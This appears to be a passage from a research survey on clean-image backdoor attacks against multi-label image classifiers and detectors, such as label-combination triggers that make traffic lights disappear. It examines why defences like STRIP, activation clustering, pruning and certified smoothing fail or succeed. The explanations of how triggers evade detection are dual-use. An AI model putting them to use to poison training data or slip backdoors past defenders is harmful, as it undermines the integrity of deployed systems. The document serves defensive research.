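They illustrated the problem by pasting hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and keeping the label "cat". A model trained on these pictures tended to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared, but a dataset nobody had tampered with could also contain many cats in hats. They also found a trigger in the unaltered data, since adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball".

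Label combinations are an extreme case because the trigger consists entirely of objects the model is supposed to recognise. A dataset that nobody had poisoned could teach the same false rule, for instance if annotators were told not to label traffic lights in busy streets. Someone who examined only the trained model could not tell whether the rule came from those instructions or from an attack.

Unlike a cat in a hat, which is still correctly labeled "cat", a street scene with a traffic light but no "traffic light" label is annotated incorrectly. Anyone who looks at the picture can see the error without knowing anything about triggers. The argument therefore limits what a defender can do without trusted labels, but it does not make the false labels undetectable.

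Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds of assumption in existing defences:

- Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal features.
- The trigger has a particular structure, such as a small size.
- Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.
- Features that occur in many examples are enough for good accuracy, so a model can do without the rare ones.

### Seven defences against one attack

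Chen and colleagues considered seven defences and concluded that their attack evades all of them. The table shows how much evidence they had for each defence. Where they name a trigger, it is always the combination of person, car and traffic light.

| Defence | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger synthesis | Nothing | Ruled out by argument |
| STRIP | One image with 50 overlays | No clear anomaly for "traffic light" |
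| Saliency maps | One image, plus sets of five in an appendix | No visible sign of the trigger |
| Activation clustering | One appearing attack | Clusters of 56% and 44% |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 clean images, 5 epochs | Attack success rate (ASR) still 65% |
| Pruning | Last convolutional layer | ASR rose while mAP fell |
| Input preprocessing | Six transformations, 10,000 clean images | ASR fell from 90% to 38%, mAP from 90% to 70% |

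### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger synthesis searches for a pattern that produces the same output when added to many different images. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Chen and colleagues argue that the method cannot work against their attack because it adds nothing to the images. This is plausible, since the people and cars in different photographs share no pixel pattern for the search to find.

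Finding a patch that makes a label disappear does not prove that a model has an object-disappearing backdoor, because a small patch over a traffic light hides it from any model.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that their attack evades DJANGO, a trigger-synthesis defence for object detectors. DJANGO optimises random patterns on clean images and treats an unusually small result as evidence of a backdoor. Their trigger is the position of a person relative to an umbrella, which no fixed patch can represent. They report no measurements of DJANGO's performance against the attack.

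Tests by Wenger and colleagues give these arguments some support. Neural Cleanse, another synthesis method, rarely found the right target label in their models with single-object triggers. They did not test Neural Cleanse on a combination of three labels.

### Altering the input

STRIP blends a suspicious image with various clean ones. If the trigger is a bright patch, it usually survives the blending and the model keeps giving the attacker's label, so the predictions vary much less than they would for an ordinary image.

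For their disappearing attack, Chen and colleagues looked for the opposite effect. They expected some overlays to hide the person or the car, which would break the trigger and make the model report the traffic light again. But the model still detected people and cars in many of the 50 blended images, and the traffic light did not stand out from the other categories.

One image is too few to show that STRIP fails in general. The blending may also have obscured the traffic light. Running a clean model on the same 50 blends would have separated that effect from the backdoor's, but Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

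Zhao and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse, a similar defence for object detectors. It adds features from other categories to an object's box and measures the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours one class. It raises an alarm if the entropy falls outside the range for clean images. The defence flagged five of 30 triggered samples in the misclassification attack and one of 30 in the disappearing attack.

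Chen and colleagues think STRIP failed because the trigger survived the overlays, whereas Zhao and colleagues think Detector Cleanse failed because the added features broke the trigger. Both explanations could be right, because STRIP needed the trigger to break and Detector Cleanse needed it to survive. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell in advance whether it will survive.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* provides stronger evidence that these methods depend on a fixed trigger. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.7 percent for fixed patterns but 28.3 percent for triggers that differed from image to image. A label combination lies between these cases because its categories stay the same while their appearance changes.

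### Mapping the important regions

Grad-CAM produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. A defender hopes the map will highlight the trigger. In the disappearing attack, the maps for "traffic light" highlighted the traffic light itself, so Chen and colleagues concluded that a defender would see nothing wrong.

The choice of map may explain this result. Grad-CAM normally keeps only the regions that raise a label's score, but in a disappearing attack the person and car lower the score for "traffic light". A map of the regions that lower the score might highlight the person and car, but Chen and colleagues do not report trying one.

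In the appearing attack, the map for the nonexistent truck mainly covered the car, one of the three trigger objects. The defender would see part of the trigger but could easily mistake the error for ordinary confusion between a car and a truck. Maps for two other absent categories, television and dog, were equally hard to interpret.

Zhao and colleagues also found no suspicious concentration in their saliency maps of YOLO-V8, although they show only example images. Neither group measured how often a person inspecting the maps would find the trigger. When Wenger and colleagues inspected single-object triggers, saliency maps highlighted the trigger in more than half the images, which is too often to dismiss the method for all natural triggers.

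### Looking for unusual internal activity

Activation clustering assumes that the poisoned examples of the target label form a small, separate group in the activations of the model's last hidden layer. The method cannot directly expose a disappearing attack, because the poisoned images no longer carry the target label. Chen and colleagues therefore tested it on the appearing attack. They reduced the activations of each training image labelled "truck" to ten numbers and ran k-means, a standard clustering method. The two clusters held 56 and 44 percent of the images.

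Chen and colleagues took the similar cluster sizes as evidence that the defence had failed, but size is a poor test here. In the invented 1,000-image dataset, adding "truck" to the trigger scenes would make 48 of the 128 truck labels false. Even a perfect separation would give clusters of 62.5 and 37.5 percent, so neither would be tiny. The number of poisoned images in each cluster would be more useful, but they do not report it. Street scenes also contain many objects, so the clusters might reflect something unrelated, such as the number of people.

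Beatrix, the detector that identified the infected class in Lin and colleagues' composite attack, uses more information about the activations. For one layer of the model, it arranges the activations in a matrix v, with a row for each channel and a column for each position in the image. It then computes the Gram matrix

G = vvᵀ

whose entries measure how strongly two channels respond at the same positions. Beatrix also computes versions based on higher powers of the activations, which give more weight to strong responses.

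For each class, Beatrix calculates the median of every entry over a small set of clean images, and the typical distance from that median. It then scores a new image by how far its entries lie outside the normal range for its predicted class. The main experiments used 30 clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix had an F1 score of 97.2 percent for the changing triggers that defeated STRIP.

The method suits composite triggers on single-label data. If a model labels a picture of an aeroplane and a car as "bird", its internal activity can differ from its activity on real birds. In an appearing attack on multi-label data, a street scene wrongly labelled "truck" might stand out in the same way. But in a disappearing attack, the predicted labels "person" and "car" are correct, so there is no wrongly predicted class to compare with.

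The defender could instead collect normal statistics for every combination, but MS-COCO has 85,400 possible combinations of up to three labels. Even if only 1,000 were common enough to matter, the defender would need 30,000 clean images at 30 per combination, or fewer if some images covered several combinations.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the average output for examples with a feature when the training set contains k such examples. The feature's strength is

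s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of adding one more. A trigger has to be strong at some value of k, because the attack fails with no poisoned examples and works with enough of them.

To estimate strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output from which examples it was trained on. An algorithm then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another. After the researchers removed the most suspicious examples and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was between 83 and 85 percent in all eight attack settings, compared with 11 to 76 percent without a defence.

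None of these attacks used label combinations as triggers, and the assumption may not hold for attacks that do. Examples of each of MS-COCO's 80 ordinary categories also reinforce one another, so the false rule about traffic lights need not be stronger than the rule for recognising a zebra.

Strength can also disappear when an attack has many examples. In one setting with 5 percent poisoning, half the dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding another made almost no difference. The estimated strengths then identified the poisoned examples barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61. Training each model on 30 percent of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. Half of the MS-COCO training set would contain about 600 trigger images, which could cause the same problem.

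Another defence in their comparison, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, relies on the assumption that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. It kept accuracy on triggered images above 82 percent in seven of the eight settings. Label combinations should partly meet this assumption, since training on images with missing traffic-light labels does not help a model recognise traffic lights elsewhere. But if the provider relabelled every trigger image, the false labels are consistent, and learning some of them helps the model predict the others.

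### Fine-tuning, pruning and preprocessing

Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images is meant to replace the false rule the model has learned. Chen and colleagues trained ML-Decoder for five epochs on 5,000 random images from the clean validation set, without changing its backbone, the part that extracts image features. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 65 percent, compared with 89.1 percent in their main experiment.

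A random sample contains few examples that contradict the false rule. A person, a car and a traffic light appear together in 1.5 percent of images, so a sample of 5,000 would include about 75 such scenes, against roughly 1,200 false examples in the original training set. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the improvement was only partial because there were few trigger scenes. A defender might do better by selecting images so that every common pair and triple of labels appears often, but would then need many more trusted labels.

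Pruning is based on the assumption that the backdoor depends on neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. This assumption fails when the trigger is a label combination, because the model also uses its neurons for people, cars and traffic lights on ordinary images. That fits Chen and colleagues' result, in which removing little-used neurons raised the attack success rate.

Other pruning methods have worked against other clean-image attacks. In their work on the CLIP-guided defence, Xu and colleagues gave several older defences correct labels for 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training data. Fine-Pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, reduced the average ASR of FLIP and GCB to 17.7 percent. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons sensitive to disturbance, reduced it to 0.3 percent, with accuracy at 84.9 percent. Both attacks alter the test image, so the results may not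 apply to ordinary street scenes.

Preprocessing relies on the assumption that transforming an image will make its trigger unrecognisable. Chen and colleagues used DeepSweep, which first fine-tunes the model on transformed clean images so that it can still recognise them. The ASR fell to 38 percent, but mAP also fell by 20 points, which would make the model much less useful.

It is also unclear what weakened the backdoor. This test retrained the whole model and used twice as many clean images as the fine-tuning test. If the sample was random, about 150 of those images contained the trigger. Fine-tuning on the same 10,000 images without the transformations would show whether the transformations helped. Since the damaged model recognised objects less well in general, some of the remaining 38 percent may be ordinary misses rather than successful attacks.

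### Resetting part of the model

*Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* uses differences in weight convergence to defend against this kind of attack. The defender resets some of the suspicious model's weights, then fine-tunes the model to weaken the backdoor. Knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, preserves accuracy over a few iterations.

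The method needs no extra clean images, a considerable advantage over the fine-tuning and preprocessing tests. According to the abstract, it was effective on two benchmark datasets.

Working without clean images also creates two risks. If the defender fine-tunes on the original training set, the model can relearn the rule from the false labels, so fine-tuning has to stop before then. If distillation trains on the suspicious model's outputs for trigger scenes, it may copy the backdoor. A useful test would therefore track the ASR and the target category's recall throughout fine-tuning, and try several label combinations with different support.

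*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities Based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin et al., 2024) also resets weights before fine-tuning. It chooses which weights to reset by measuring how much each neuron's weights change during unlearning, and reports good results against eight backdoor attacks on three datasets. This choice could matter a great deal for label combinations, because resetting the neurons that recognise traffic lights would remove that ability along with the false rule.

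### Separating poisoned data with CLIP

The CLIP-guided defence of Xu and colleagues goes back to the training data to repair the model. It uses CLIP to score how well each label fits its image, and also checks how easily the suspicious model learned the label in its first five epochs. If the model learned it very easily, this suggests that the image contains a trigger even though its label is correct.

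By default, the defence treats about 70 percent of the data as clean and trains the model to predict the labels of these examples. It also trains the model not to predict the labels of the most suspicious examples, and uses CLIP's predictions to guide what it should learn instead. When the model was trained only on the data treated as clean, clean-image attacks still had an average ASR of 97.2 percent. Training it not to predict the suspicious labels as well reduced this to 37.2 percent, and adding CLIP's guidance brought it close to zero.

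The table compares the ASR after several defences on CIFAR-10 with 5 percent poisoning.

| Defence | What it relies on | FLIP | GCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Poisoned examples are learned unusually fast | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Entropy Pruning | Backdoor neurons have unusual activity | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| DBD | Image features learned without labels | 1.6 | 6.9 |
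| CLIP-guided defence | A separate model's judgement of the labels | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The two defences that depend on signs of poisoning in the suspicious model had almost no effect, while the two that use information independent of the labels worked well. DBD took about 27,000 seconds, compared with 1,154 for the CLIP-guided defence, including the initial training.

Xu and colleagues tested only single-label attacks. The attack closest to a label combination mixed features from two classes and labelled the image as a third. The defence reduced the ASR from 85.0 to 0.3 percent in one version and from 77.7 to 1.2 percent in another. CLIP might confuse the two classes in the picture, but nothing there would lead it to choose the third, so the false label stood out.

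An appearing attack also adds a label for something absent from the picture. In a disappearing attack, every remaining label is correct, so CLIP would have to detect the missing one, and the published test does not measure whether it can. The defence also failed against one attack on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where CLIP was 13.4 percent accurate and the attack success rate remained at 100 percent. CLIP could have similar difficulty with small or distant traffic lights.

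### Guarantees against a limited number of false labels

A certified defence guarantees that a particular prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a certain number of training examples. It does not look for the trigger. Chen and colleagues cite *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, by Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), which presents a certified defence against false labels.

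Randomised smoothing adds noise to the training labels. For a yes-or-no label such as "traffic light", the defender flips each label with probability η and trains a model. The final prediction is the answer that most models would give if the defender repeated this many times. When the labels are already noisy, a few deliberate changes to them make little difference to the distribution of models.

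A bound based on relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, makes this precise. If a share p of the noisy models gives the same answer, the majority cannot change as long as the number of altered labels, r, satisfies

r < −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η)]

If the defender randomly flips 40 percent of the labels and 99.9 percent of the models trained on them agree, this method guarantees that up to 34 false labels won't change the prediction. The MS-COCO attack changed about 1,200 labels. To cover that many with 96.2 percent agreement, the defender would have to flip 49 percent of the labels, which would make them almost random. Models trained on such labels would rarely agree that often about whether a photograph contains a traffic light.

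In partition-based voting, the defender divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each changed example can affect only one model, so if all n models agree on a yes-or-no label, changing fewer than n/2 examples cannot change the result. The next table applies this to 80,000 training images, assuming a unanimous vote.

| Number of models | Images per model | Changed images covered |
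|---|---|---|
| 51 | about 1,570 | 25 |
| 201 | about 400 | 100 |
| 561 | about 143 | 280 |
| 2,401 | about 33 | 1,200 |

Thirty-three photographs are far too few to train a model on 80 categories. Covering even the 280 changed images in the trigger-length experiment would leave each model only about 143 images to train on. Any disagreement between the models reduces the number of changed images covered. Khaddaj and colleagues likewise conclude that partition methods can certify only a very small number of poisoned examples and considerably reduce accuracy.

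A defence can sometimes withstand more poisoned examples than it certifies, but random partitions are poorly suited to this attack. With 51 models, each part would contain about 24 trigger scenes, all without the "traffic light" label. Every model would train on data with the same false rule and the same poisoning rate as the full dataset, so the majority could vote for the attacker's answer.
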